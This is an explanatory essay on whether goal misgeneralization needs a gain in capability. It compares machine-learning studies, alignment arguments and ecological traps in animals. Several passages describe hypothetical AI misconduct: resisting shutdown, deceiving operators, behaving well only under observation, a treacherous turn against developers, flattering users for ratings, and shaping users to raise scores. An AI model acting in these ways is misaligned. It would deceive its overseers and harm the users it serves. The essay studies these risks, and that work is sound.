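# Does goal failure in a new environment require greater intelligence?

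## What would it mean for a goal to fail with no gain in capability?

A system that behaves well in the environment where it learned or evolved can behave badly in another. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study this problem as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Alignment researchers disagree about the role of intelligence in these failures. Some link the worst failures to a leap in ability, as Nate Soares does in the scenario he named the "sharp left turn", while others hold that a changed environment is enough. Biologists study a similar problem in animals whose instincts misfire in unfamiliar surroundings.

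*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent was no better at the game than before. It still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

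The levels on which the agent practised make up its training environment. Moving the coin produced a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it now acts. The right-hand end of the level was a proxy, a cue or target that accompanies the intended outcome in the old environment but may not in the new one. The result was a goal failure, in which a system still acts competently but no longer brings about the outcome for which training, or natural selection, favoured it. Machine-learning researchers call a goal failure goal misgeneralization when it follows a distribution shift and the training signal was correct. The signal in CoinRun was correct because, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin.

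In a capability failure, by contrast, the system's skills break down and it achieves nothing coherent. Slides by Langosco and colleagues give an example from the same game, where a change in image contrast corrupts what the agent sees. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner faithfully and accumulated penalties. Its score was far lower in the second case, because a stuck agent usually scores zero or one.

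Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. They calculate how probable an agent's recorded path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that serves no goal. If the first probability is higher and the reward is still low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, one policy (a rule that assigns actions to situations) reliably walked to where the target used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. For a policy whose skills had broken down, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in large environments, so most studies judge the behaviour directly.

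### Why good training behaviour leaves the goal open

Training selects for behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour in a limited set of situations. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a flight-booking assistant simple enough to check by hand. The assistant searches for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce a user's past bookings, then books the flight with the highest weighted sum. The user, Alice, has true weights of −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But weights of 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who enjoys expensive night flights, reproduce her past bookings equally well.

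| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: non-stop, night, cost 7 | **−10** | **9** |
| Past choice: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: non-stop, day, cost 4 | **−4** | 4 |
| New choice: non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | **11** |

The past choice comes from Shah and colleagues' example, and the new choice is invented. Bold type marks the winner under each set of weights. In the past choice, only one flight was non-stop, and it won under both sets of weights because both penalize stops. In the new choice, both flights are non-stop, so the two sets of weights favor different flights, and the assistant books the one Alice likes less. The assistant is no more intelligent than before and applies the same weights and method to a different list of flights.

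Let Opt(R, s) be the set of policies that earn the most reward in situation s under the reward function R. Suppose that a second reward function R′ satisfies Opt(R′, s) ⊆ Opt(R, s) in every training situation, so that every policy that is best for R′ is also best for R. A policy that pursues R′ optimally then earns the maximum reward under R throughout training, so the training reward cannot select against it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If two objectives make the same policies optimal in training but diverge substantially elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between fully capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong objective.

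The agreement need not be perfect either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which nearly always lies in the top-left corner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheese lies elsewhere in 1% of training mazes and that each maze is worth at most one point. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Real training stops when a policy is good enough, and if that means within 0.02 points of the best, this mouse passes. In mazes where the cheese is nearly always somewhere else, the same mouse will miss most of the points it could have earned.

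Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because developers usually test on a randomly held-back part of the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape. The paper also describes rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

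This shows that goal failure is possible, but not that it is common. Several goals may fit a system's training, and the one it learns depends on which is easiest for its learning method to pick up. Langosco and colleagues state that an agent will not necessarily learn a proxy just because one exists.

A wrong action in a new environment also need not come from a wrong goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments turn out for its usual patients, then meets patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two different causal models fit everything the AI has observed. One gives the treatments expected outcomes of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.4 and 0.8, so an AI whose goal has not changed could choose either treatment. An observer who sees only the choice cannot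 tell whether a wrong one came from a mistaken belief or a wrong goal.

### What counts as an animal's goal

Biologists speak of what a trait is for, even though natural selection has no intentions and a moth has no designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) surveys ways to explain this without appealing to a mind. On the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection spread or kept the trait. Pumping blood is therefore a function of the heart, but holding up glasses is not a function of the nose, even though it is useful.

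Cofnas (2016) builds on this account in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defining mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing its selected effect, or makes it worse at doing so. For example, a marine bacterium carries tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, pull it toward magnetic north. This is also downward, away from the oxygen-rich surface water it needs to avoid. In the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would steer it up toward the oxygen. The bacterium would swim as well as ever, and the example doesn't require it to want anything. The definition that Shah and colleagues use for machines likewise depends on whether the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, and does not require an inner representation of a goal.

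One can also ask whether the whole organism, rather than a single trait, is failing. Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines when biologists may treat an organism as if it were trying to achieve something. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks this works only if the organism's traits share the single purpose of enhancing its fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. Judging the organism can give a different answer from judging the trait. For example, mice on an island without cats have escape reflexes that no longer do their job, which is a mismatch by Cofnas's definition, yet the mice are better off. The term "evolutionary trap" is narrower than "mismatch" and covers only cases in which an animal prefers, or fails to avoid, an option that lowers its survival or reproduction. These cases are the closest counterparts to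 an agent that runs past its coin.

Some critics of the selected-effects account complain that a trait's selective history is often impossible to check. Others say the account is too simple for traits whose value depends on how common they already are. These objections are strongest where the history is obscure, but there is much less doubt about what selection favoured in courtship or the search for food.

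### Holding capability fixed

Capability here means what a system can do when directed to, whether or not it actually pursues that outcome. For example, an agent that ignores a coin may still be able to fetch one. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, gets it to do the task well. They call a system's failure goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new environment, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not impose.

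For an AI model, "no gain in capability" therefore means that the model keeps the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and scores no higher on a separate test of skill. The test is needed because a model with unchanged weights can do more with a search engine. Prompts complicate the test, because a prompt can raise the score by drawing out a latent capability without adding a new one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour that stays well above a baseline across similar questions and prompts. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can draw out, from absent ones, which need training.

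For an animal, no gain in capability means the same genome and the same brain. A species with culture is harder to classify. Modern humans inherit much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do vastly more with them, so whether their capability has risen depends on whether we measure the person or the society.

It also matters when the environment changes. In a shift after learning, an agent whose instincts or weights are already fixed enters new surroundings. The magnetic bacterium and the CoinRun agent are examples. This is the clearest test of the environment's own effect, because nothing inside the agent changes. In a shift during learning, the agent grows up or trains in the new environment and learns different things there. Cofnas describes hand-reared jackdaws that court humans when they mature. Such a bird may court as skilfully as any other jackdaw, but its brain has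 developed differently from a wild bird's, so a comparison has to show that the two differ in their target and not in their abilities.

Sometimes an agent's own abilities change its environment, causing an agent-made shift. Shah and colleagues had an agent learn continuously in a small world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. At first the agent was so unskilled that any improvement increased its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and its reward dropped to almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut fewer. Because the agent's growing skill caused the change in its environment, this case can't show what happens when capability stays level.

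### Separating the environment from capability

Measuring the effect of each factor requires testing a less capable and a more capable system in both the old environment and the new one. The percentages below are invented and show the share of trials that end in goal failure.

| | Lower capability | Higher capability |
|---|---|---|
| Old environment | 2% | 2% |
| New environment | 40% | 60% |

Moving the weaker system to the new environment raises its failure rate by 38 percentage points (40 minus 2). Greater capability adds nothing in the old environment. Together the two changes add 58 points, 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those 20 points are the interaction, the extra failures that appear only when a more capable system is in a new environment.

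Someone who sees only the top-left cell (a weak system in its original environment) and the bottom-right cell (a strong system in a new one) would see the failure rate rise from 2% to 60%, and could attribute the whole increase to intelligence or the whole increase to the environment. Many real comparisons have this problem, because developers tend to deploy stronger systems in new environments. The bottom-left cell, with the weak system in the new environment, shows whether goals can fail without a gain in capability.

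Even the full table can be misleading if it leaves out capability failures. Suppose that in 100 trials in the new environment, the weaker system breaks down completely in 33 and pursues the wrong goal in 40. Its rate of goal failure is then about 60% among the 67 trials in which it acts coherently. Suppose also that a stronger system never breaks down and has the same 60% rate across all its trials. The stronger system's goal would be no less reliable than the weaker one's. The entire interaction would come from its better skills, which turn some breakdowns into competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of failure does more damage.

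### Necessary, sufficient or aggravating

Someone who blames goal failure on rising intelligence could mean that greater capability is necessary for goal failure, that it is sufficient, or that it makes goal failure more likely or more harmful. Different evidence bears on each claim.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a goal can fail only if capability increases. In the counterexample, the system must still act competently, fail to do what it was selected or trained to do, and have gained no capability since it last succeeded. The hypothetical flight-booking assistant meets these conditions. Whether real animals and trained models do is an empirical question.

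In one sense, goal failure does require capability. Langosco and colleagues list robust skills among the preconditions, because an agent that has only memorized a sequence of moves can't act competently once its surroundings change. But this is a minimum level of skill, and a system can stay above it for its whole existence without improving. Someone who thinks goal failure requires greater intelligence could argue that only fairly sophisticated systems have goals, which would rule out the bacterium and the booking assistant. The counterexample would then have to be a more sophisticated system whose abilities had still not grown.

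Greater capability would be sufficient for goal failure if it caused failure even when the environment stayed the same. It does not in the invented table, where both systems fail 2% of the time in the old environment. But a system capable enough to transform its surroundings may soon change that environment itself. Greater capability could then be enough to cause a failure, by way of the changed environment.

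Examples of goals failing with no gain in capability would not refute the remaining claim, that capability makes goal failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one way this claim could be true, using an agent that plans by combining a model of how the world responds to its actions with a model of which outcomes are rewarding. Improving the first model will probably reduce the agent's capability failures. But if the second model is systematically biased, the same improvement can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong outcome. Testing the claim requires comparing systems of different ability in the same new environment, and measuring how much harm each failure does as well as how often failures occur.

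## Why do some researchers link goal failure to rising intelligence?

The best-known argument that capability drives goal failure comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem* predicted that some team will eventually build an AI whose skills carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI would not need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares argued that the AI's alignment would not carry over with its skills, a divergence known as the sharp left turn. The AI might gain these skills by improving itself, but Soares doesn't assume that it will. He has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

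### The case for capability

Soares expects a system's skills to carry over to new situations better than good goals do. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that learns enough of them tends to become competent in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at MIRI, shares this expectation and explains the difference in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can correct. A wrong goal that scores perfectly in training, like the CoinRun agent's, produces no such errors.

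Soares adds that safeguards weaken as an AI becomes more capable. He imagines a company that trains an AI on video games and teaches it to let certain characters remove it from the game, so that it will accept being shut down. The company also trains it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and finds that it answers moral questions well. Soares predicts that after the leap in capability, the AI will try to avoid shutdown, and will deceive its operators if that helps, because it can achieve almost any goal better by staying switched on. He expects the AI to keep one thing the company taught it, which is not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, because that lesson is about accuracy.

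In Soares's argument, the faulty goal exists before the leap in capability, and he writes that the leap causes the AI's alignment to be "revealed to be shallow". An unfamiliar environment might reveal the same fault in an AI that had learned nothing new. The leap also includes a change of environment, since the AI starts to work well in domains far from its training. Capability matters more in the argument's shutdown example, because the safeguard fails when the AI becomes able to reason about its own survival.

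Soares offers an analogy with human evolution but no experiments. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. Steven Byrnes's 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than capabilities.

Two of Yudkowsky's numbered points bear on the role of intelligence. Point 16 concerns the loss function, the formula that scores a system during training. He argues that even if the formula is exactly right, training on it does not create an inner copy that the system will keep pursuing in new environments. His evidence is that natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet humans do not explicitly pursue it. This argument does not depend on the system becoming smarter.

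In point 15, Yudkowsky thinks that fast gains in capability are likely and may simultaneously break many of the conditions on which alignment depends. He writes that humans departed from reproductive fitness long after they took up farming, in a burst of change that included contraception. He attributes this to more advanced technology, more self-reflection and more influence from culture. But technology and culture are part of the environment in which each new person grows up, while reflection happens in the person's own head. So in the human case, which Yudkowsky calls "our one data point", capability and environment changed together.

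### Small deviations and new options

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains where the faulty goals would come from. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter long before any of them could have understood what it was, so natural selection favoured an urge to hoard nuts, which works without understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that AIs will also pick up shallow drives early in training and keep them as they become more intelligent. They write that such drives stop matching what the training rewarded once a creature is more intelligent and has more technology to choose from.

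In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says slight deviations in a weak AI can become large once the AI is smarter. As an invented example, suppose an assistant always picks the reply the user will rate highest, while its designers care about how much the reply helps.

| Reply | User's rating | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 7 | 8 |
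| Honest advice with a compliment | 8 | 7 |
| Vague advice | 4 | 3 |
| Telling the user that they are a genius and need no advice | 10 | −10 |

If only the first three replies are available, the assistant adds the compliment, and the user loses one point of benefit (8 minus 7). If the fourth is also available, the assistant picks it, and the user loses 18 points (8 minus −10). The assistant's goal is high ratings in both cases. The fourth reply might become attractive because the assistant has become clever enough to make it convincing or because the user is more gullible, but the loss is the same.

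The supplement's example resembles the gullible user. Training often rewarded language models for flattery, and the resulting drive to flatter does the most damage when a user is at risk of psychosis. In the interview, Soares supposes that nobody who rated replies during training was at such risk. If so, the model failed because it met a new kind of user, without having become more capable. A review in Lawfare likewise reads the chapter as being about strange goals that trigger dangerous behaviour in new environments.

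Soares also argues that steadily improving behaviour is weak evidence of a good goal, because an AI whose goal only overlaps with helping people would also improve in training. An observer has to look for cases where the two goals lead to different actions, and either a change of environment or a gain in intelligence can create such cases.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the book's argument would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He also suspects that a mind's training can help us predict what it will want later. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's review, goes further and argues that people could have predicted our taste for ice cream. He says any creature with limited senses will have rough detectors for things that used to be good for it, and a new object that closely resembles those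 things will set them off. This explanation requires a new object but no increase in intelligence.

### The exchange between Dewey and Ngo

In 2021, the alignment researchers Daniel Dewey and Richard Ngo debated whether a changed environment explains these failures at all. Dewey's *My understanding of the alignment problem* had named two main problems, and he expected both to get worse as models became more capable. One was evaluation breakdown, in which a model's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators to understand, so the model can earn good ratings by hiding bad outcomes.

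The other was high-level distribution shift, in which the basic workings of the world stay the same but the broader situation changes. A model might begin to commit fraud once it could get away with it, or go on maximizing a company's growth during a national emergency. The model can still predict what its actions will do, so it remains competent, and the result is a goal failure rather than a capability failure.

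Ngo replied that this did not capture the main worry. A model could stay in the same environment and become more intelligent during training, until it realised it could turn on its developers. He argued that humans first evolved the abilities and aims that make us a threat to other species, and then used them to change our surroundings, so the shift was a consequence of the underlying problem. He added that everything in the real world undergoes distribution shift all the time, so the concept does little to narrow down what goes wrong.

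Dewey thought both cases fitted his scheme. Suppose a model discovers a harmful behaviour as it gets smarter. Either the behaviour appears in training and the developers fail to recognise it as harmful, which is evaluation breakdown, or it appears only in situations that the training did not cover, which is distribution shift. An earlier version's good behaviour would not show that the current model is safe, because further training can change how a model acts.

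Dewey imagined someone trying to evolve humans who reproduce well but don't harm other species. This person would see humans do little harm in the ancestral environment and a great deal in the environments humans later created. They might then wish they had tested humans in other circumstances, or kept them in a sandbox where the situations stayed the same.

Ngo answered that, on this definition, any catastrophe is a distribution shift problem, since the agent caused no catastrophes in training. He accepted that shifts happen before catastrophes but denied that they are an interesting way to describe the cause. He compared this, admittedly unfairly, to saying that humans are dangerous because some of them now live outside the places where they evolved. Most dangerous behaviour does happen in those new places, but the danger comes from human cognition.

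Dewey has the stronger argument about classification. His scheme has a separate category for harm that evaluators overlook during training, so it doesn't treat every failure as a distribution shift. High-level shifts are also a narrower class than change in general, because they leave the agent's knowledge of the world usable. Developers can also act on the scheme, for example by widening the range of training situations or restricting where they use the model.

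Ngo's argument about causes is stronger than Dewey's. If a smarter model misbehaves in exactly the situations it trained on, Dewey can blame the evaluators but not a new environment. Ngo's comparison also shows that most changes of environment are harmless, so we still have to explain why a particular change did harm. But his examples show only that rising intelligence can cause a failure, and he does not claim that every failure requires it.

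### Agents that change their own environment

In the human history that Ngo describes, the agents caused the shift themselves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study such shifts in machine learning and contrast them with shifts that would have happened anyway. A system trained to predict crashes from summer data may later encounter snowy roads, but it didn't cause the snow. If a system warns drivers of a collision and they brake, it has changed the data it will see next. That change is welcome, but others are not. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning what its users like, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

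Krueger and colleagues built a small test to see when a learner will make its task easier instead of solving it as intended. The learner had to predict two numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. However, a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, and therefore easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary methods kept to the intended solution. Learners could fail the test at high rates when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Ordinary training corrected only the current guess, while population-based training selected learners by their later results, which included the benefits of having changed the task.

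The team found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Recommenders with the extra layer of training changed users' interests earlier, faster and more. Even when two recommenders performed equally well, the one with the extra layer caused larger changes in the user base, so better recommendations don't explain the difference. The simulation guaranteed that recommendations would influence users, so it can't show how large the effect is in a real service. But it does show that a simple system can transform its surroundings, and that the size of the change depends on what its training rewards as well as its skill.

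In the human case, greater capability led to a new environment, which may then have led to the failure. Ngo stresses the first step and Dewey the second. To find out whether the failure required greater capability, one would have to know how people would behave in a modern environment they had no part in creating.

### Is becoming smarter a distribution shift?

Yudkowsky's point 12 could reconcile the two positions. He calls operating at a high level of intelligence "a drastic shift in distribution" from operating at a lower one, because it opens up new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking. On that view, Ngo's model undergoes a distribution shift by becoming smarter, even if its environment stays the same.

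Whether this settles the dispute depends on what counts as an agent's situation. Let O(a, w) be the set of options that agent a can find in world w. A smarter agent a′ in the same world has the options O(a′, w), and the original agent in a new world w′ has the options O(a, w′). Either set may contain a harmful option that O(a, w) lacked. Both changes are distribution shifts if an agent's situation includes the options it can find, but only the move to w′ is a shift if the situation is just the world outside the agent. Dewey and Ngo could therefore agree on everything that happens when an agent grows smarter in a fixed environment and still disagree on whether to call it a shift.

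In other cases the dispute is about facts. Even if every gain in intelligence counts as a distribution shift, some shifts involve no such gain. Moving the coin in CoinRun, for example, did not make the agent smarter by any definition. The two kinds of change also call for different precautions. A developer worried about new environments should test a finished model in as many settings as possible, while one worried about new abilities should repeat the same tests after each round of training. The narrower definition of distribution shift, which counts only changes in the outside world, lets experimenters vary the environment and the model's abilities separately.

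New ways of thinking are harder to fit into this comparison. An agent that begins to reflect on its own goals might revise them, and it would then choose differently even among its old options. Moving to a new environment would not have that effect on an agent that cannot reflect.

### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the option that Ngo's model discovers the "treacherous turn." A weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to pursue its own goals directly. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots do less unintended damage. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true until an AI becomes intelligent enough to make the turn.

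To make a turn of this kind, an AI has to be capable enough to understand that its developers would stop it if they knew what it wanted, and to judge whether it could defeat them. An agent that runs past a coin does neither. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes the closely related problem of deceptive alignment as a concern about very capable models, which might understand enough about their training to behave well in order to avoid modification. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* treats deceptive alignment and goal misgeneralization as separate problems.

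The AI's early cooperation may be sincere. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, points out that a weak agent may cooperate because trade is the best way to get what it wants, and stop once it can take it by force. Bostrom gives another example, an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. The AI had nothing to hide until it became intelligent enough to discover that method.

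The treacherous turn is hard to test for in advance. In point 14, Yudkowsky argues that an AI will seriously consider overthrowing its developers only when it expects to win. Researchers can give a weaker AI a toy version of that choice and train it not to rebel, but he expects this training to produce patches that would fail in a superintelligence.

Even so, the AI must be highly capable, but its abilities do not have to be rising when it turns, because the opportunity can come from a change in its environment. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes a model that behaves well only under observation and could detect the shift from training to deployment. Such a model could turn on the day its developers released it, with the same weights as the day before. The paper adds that a distribution shift can cause bad behaviour without any deception.

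### What each author claims

None of these researchers says that a goal can fail only if capability increases. Yudkowsky comes closest in point 13, where he writes that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence, such as an AI deliberately deceiving its programmers, will not naturally appear at safe levels of capability. But he doesn't claim this about all of them, and he discusses ways to produce some of them early on purpose.

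| Author | Role of greater capability | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | A large leap breaks alignment by default | Sufficient, unless developers find a technical solution |
| Yudkowsky, point 15 | Fast gains may break many safeguards at once | Aggravating |
| Yudkowsky, point 16 | None stated | None of the three |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Small deviations become large ones | Aggravating |
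| Dewey | Harmful behaviour becomes more likely | Aggravating |
| Ngo | A model can turn dangerous in an unchanged environment | Sufficient in some cases |
| Bostrom | An AI turns once it is strong enough or finds a new method | Necessary for the treacherous turn, but not for goal failure in general |

Soares makes the strongest general claim, that alignment will "predictably" fail in a sharp left turn, but he also writes that developers might keep a system aligned through the turn or align it afterwards. In a follow-up post, he says only that the turn "seems likely" to break many existing alignment properties. A weak system whose goal failed in a new environment would not contradict him or any of the other researchers.

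## What happens to unchanged animals in a changed environment?

Many animals now live among street lamps, roads and solar panels that humans built. If a turtle hatchling crawls toward a street lamp instead of the sea, the cause cannot be that turtles have become more intelligent. In such cases, researchers can separate the effect of a new environment from the effect of greater capability, which is hard to do with human history.

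Cofnas defines an evolutionary mismatch as a case where a changed environment keeps a trait from serving its function. For example, the pale, speckled wings of England's peppered moths hid them against lichen-covered trees until factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark. The wings developed as before but no longer hid the moths, whatever the moths did, so bad choices did not cause the failure.

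In *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002), Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman describe an evolutionary trap as a bad choice that an animal makes by relying on a cue that used to lead to good outcomes. The animal survives or reproduces less well as a result. If the choice is about where to live, they call it an ecological trap. National Geographic (2013) shows a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. The frog's response evolved long before such lights existed, and natural selection has not yet removed it.

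### How a trap forms

An animal often has to choose before it can know the consequences, so it relies on a cue. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes a hypothetical insect-eating bird that settles where the vegetation looks fresh and green. In the past, greener vegetation meant more insects later in the season, so birds that followed this cue raised more young and passed the preference on. Foresters then spray part of the wood with an insecticide that kills the insects but leaves the vegetation green. The bird still settles by greenness, so it is as likely to choose the sprayed part as the unsprayed part. Greenness is a proxy for insects, as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level is a proxy for the coin.

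The spraying makes an attractive option worse. A trap can also form when a bad option becomes more attractive, or when both changes happen together. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017), a paper about using such traps to control pests, gives real examples of all three.

| Change in the environment | Imagined example | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad option becomes more attractive | Planting shrubs makes a poor habitat look like a good one | Asphalt reflects light as water does, and aquatic insects lay eggs on it |
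| An attractive option becomes worse | Insecticide kills the insects but leaves the vegetation green | Endangered bark beetles lay eggs in stacked timber that later goes to a mill |
| Both | The insecticide also makes the vegetation glisten | Logging creates abrupt forest edges, which attract both nesting birds and the mammals that raid nests |

People sometimes create evolutionary traps while trying to help wildlife. A project in the Negev Desert planted trees, which gave perches to birds that hunt an endangered lizard. The lizards ignored trees when choosing habitat, so they did not avoid the danger. Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, ranked such restoration projects third among the human causes of these traps.

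Traps also differ in how strongly they attract animals. An option is a trap if animals choose it at least as often as an available alternative, even though they would survive and reproduce better with the alternative. Robertson and Hutto call it an equal-preference trap if animals choose the two equally often, and a severe trap if they prefer the worse option.

A preference for poor habitat can decide whether a population survives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each adult bird raises 1.5 young to adulthood in a good habitat and 0.5 in a poor one. If the birds split equally between the two, the average is 1 and the population holds steady. If 90% choose the poor habitat, the average falls to 0.6 and the population shrinks by 40% in a generation.

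Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing looked for this pattern in 27 papers that measured how much a trap reduced animals' survival or reproduction. The average reduction was 1.3 on a standardized scale on which researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. It was larger in severe traps than in equal-preference traps, but the margins of error overlapped. The clearest result was that survival or reproduction fell most where a bad option had become more attractive and nothing else had changed.

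The trap that harms each animal most isn't necessarily the one most likely to wipe out a species. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) used a model to compare two kinds of change, and found that degrading an existing habitat was more likely to lead to extinction than adding a new trap. One likely reason is that a new trap leaves the good habitat intact for any animals that stay there.

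### What a study has to show

To demonstrate an ecological trap, researchers must show that animals like an option at least as much as the available alternatives, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. Counting animals is not enough to show a preference, because a poor habitat may be crowded with animals that dominant ones have driven out of a better one. Robertson and Hutto recommend choice experiments, or watching which sites migrating animals occupy first. An animal that takes a poor option because no better one is within reach is not in a trap.

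These two requirements match the two parts of a goal failure. A consistent preference is evidence that the animal can still find and select its target. The measure of survival or reproduction shows that the target no longer brings the result that led selection to favour it. A falling population would not establish either part.

Few studies have met this standard. In 2006, Robertson and Hutto found only a handful of solid examples of ecological traps. In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein (2019) screened 594 papers and found 43, covering 100 species, that demonstrated a trap in species whose conservation status was known. The search also collected any paper that cited, or was cited by, three main papers on the subject, so the other 551 were not all failed attempts to find a trap.

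About half of the 100 species were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of all birds and 20% of all mammals. Robertson and Blumstein caution that this does not prove that traps endanger species, because scientists may study rare species more. The review shows that traps affect many kinds of animal, but for the same reason it can't be used to estimate how common traps are.

### Turtle hatchlings and street lamps

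Sea turtles usually hatch at night and head for the brighter horizon, which on a natural beach is above the sea. Dark dunes on the landward side help guide them toward the water. On a developed beach, the brightest lights may be inland, and a hatchling that follows them can die of exhaustion or dehydration, or become easy prey.

McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, measured how often this happens on a built-up stretch of the Florida coast. Between 2018 and 2023, hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests. At 377 of these nests (36%), the tracks of at least five hatchlings strayed from the path to the sea. On average, about half the hatchlings from an affected nest strayed. Of the hatchlings that strayed, 39% eventually reached the water and 6% reached roads or car parks.

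Hatchlings went astray more often on nights with less moonlight, probably because lamps stand out more against a dark sky. The moon's phase doesn't change how capable a hatchling is, so this pattern suggests that the light around the nest was the cause. The position of the nests is also evidence for this. An average of 29% of nests on the upper part of the beach were affected each year, compared with 49% in the middle, perhaps because dunes and walls hid the lamps from the higher nests.

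According to *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, artificial light can draw hatchlings away from the sea and can also interfere with their ability to keep to a constant direction. A hatchling that crawls steadily to a lamp shows goal failure, while one that wanders because it can no longer hold a course shows capability failure. The Florida survey counted both as disorientation, so the share of nests with goal failures must be below its total of 36%, unless the survey left smaller groups of stray hatchlings uncounted.

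Lamps can also make a good nesting site seem bad. Robertson and Blumstein note that adult females avoid laying eggs on lamp-lit beaches, even where the sand is suitable.

### Insects that lay their eggs on roads

Light reflected from a smooth, dark surface is polarized, which means its waves vibrate mainly in one direction. Water is the main natural source of horizontally polarized light, and many aquatic insects use that light to find a place to lay their eggs, but asphalt produces it too. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes two seasons of observing six species of mayfly swarm, mate and lay eggs on a road beside a creek near Budapest. A female's egg packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none laid on asphalt survive.

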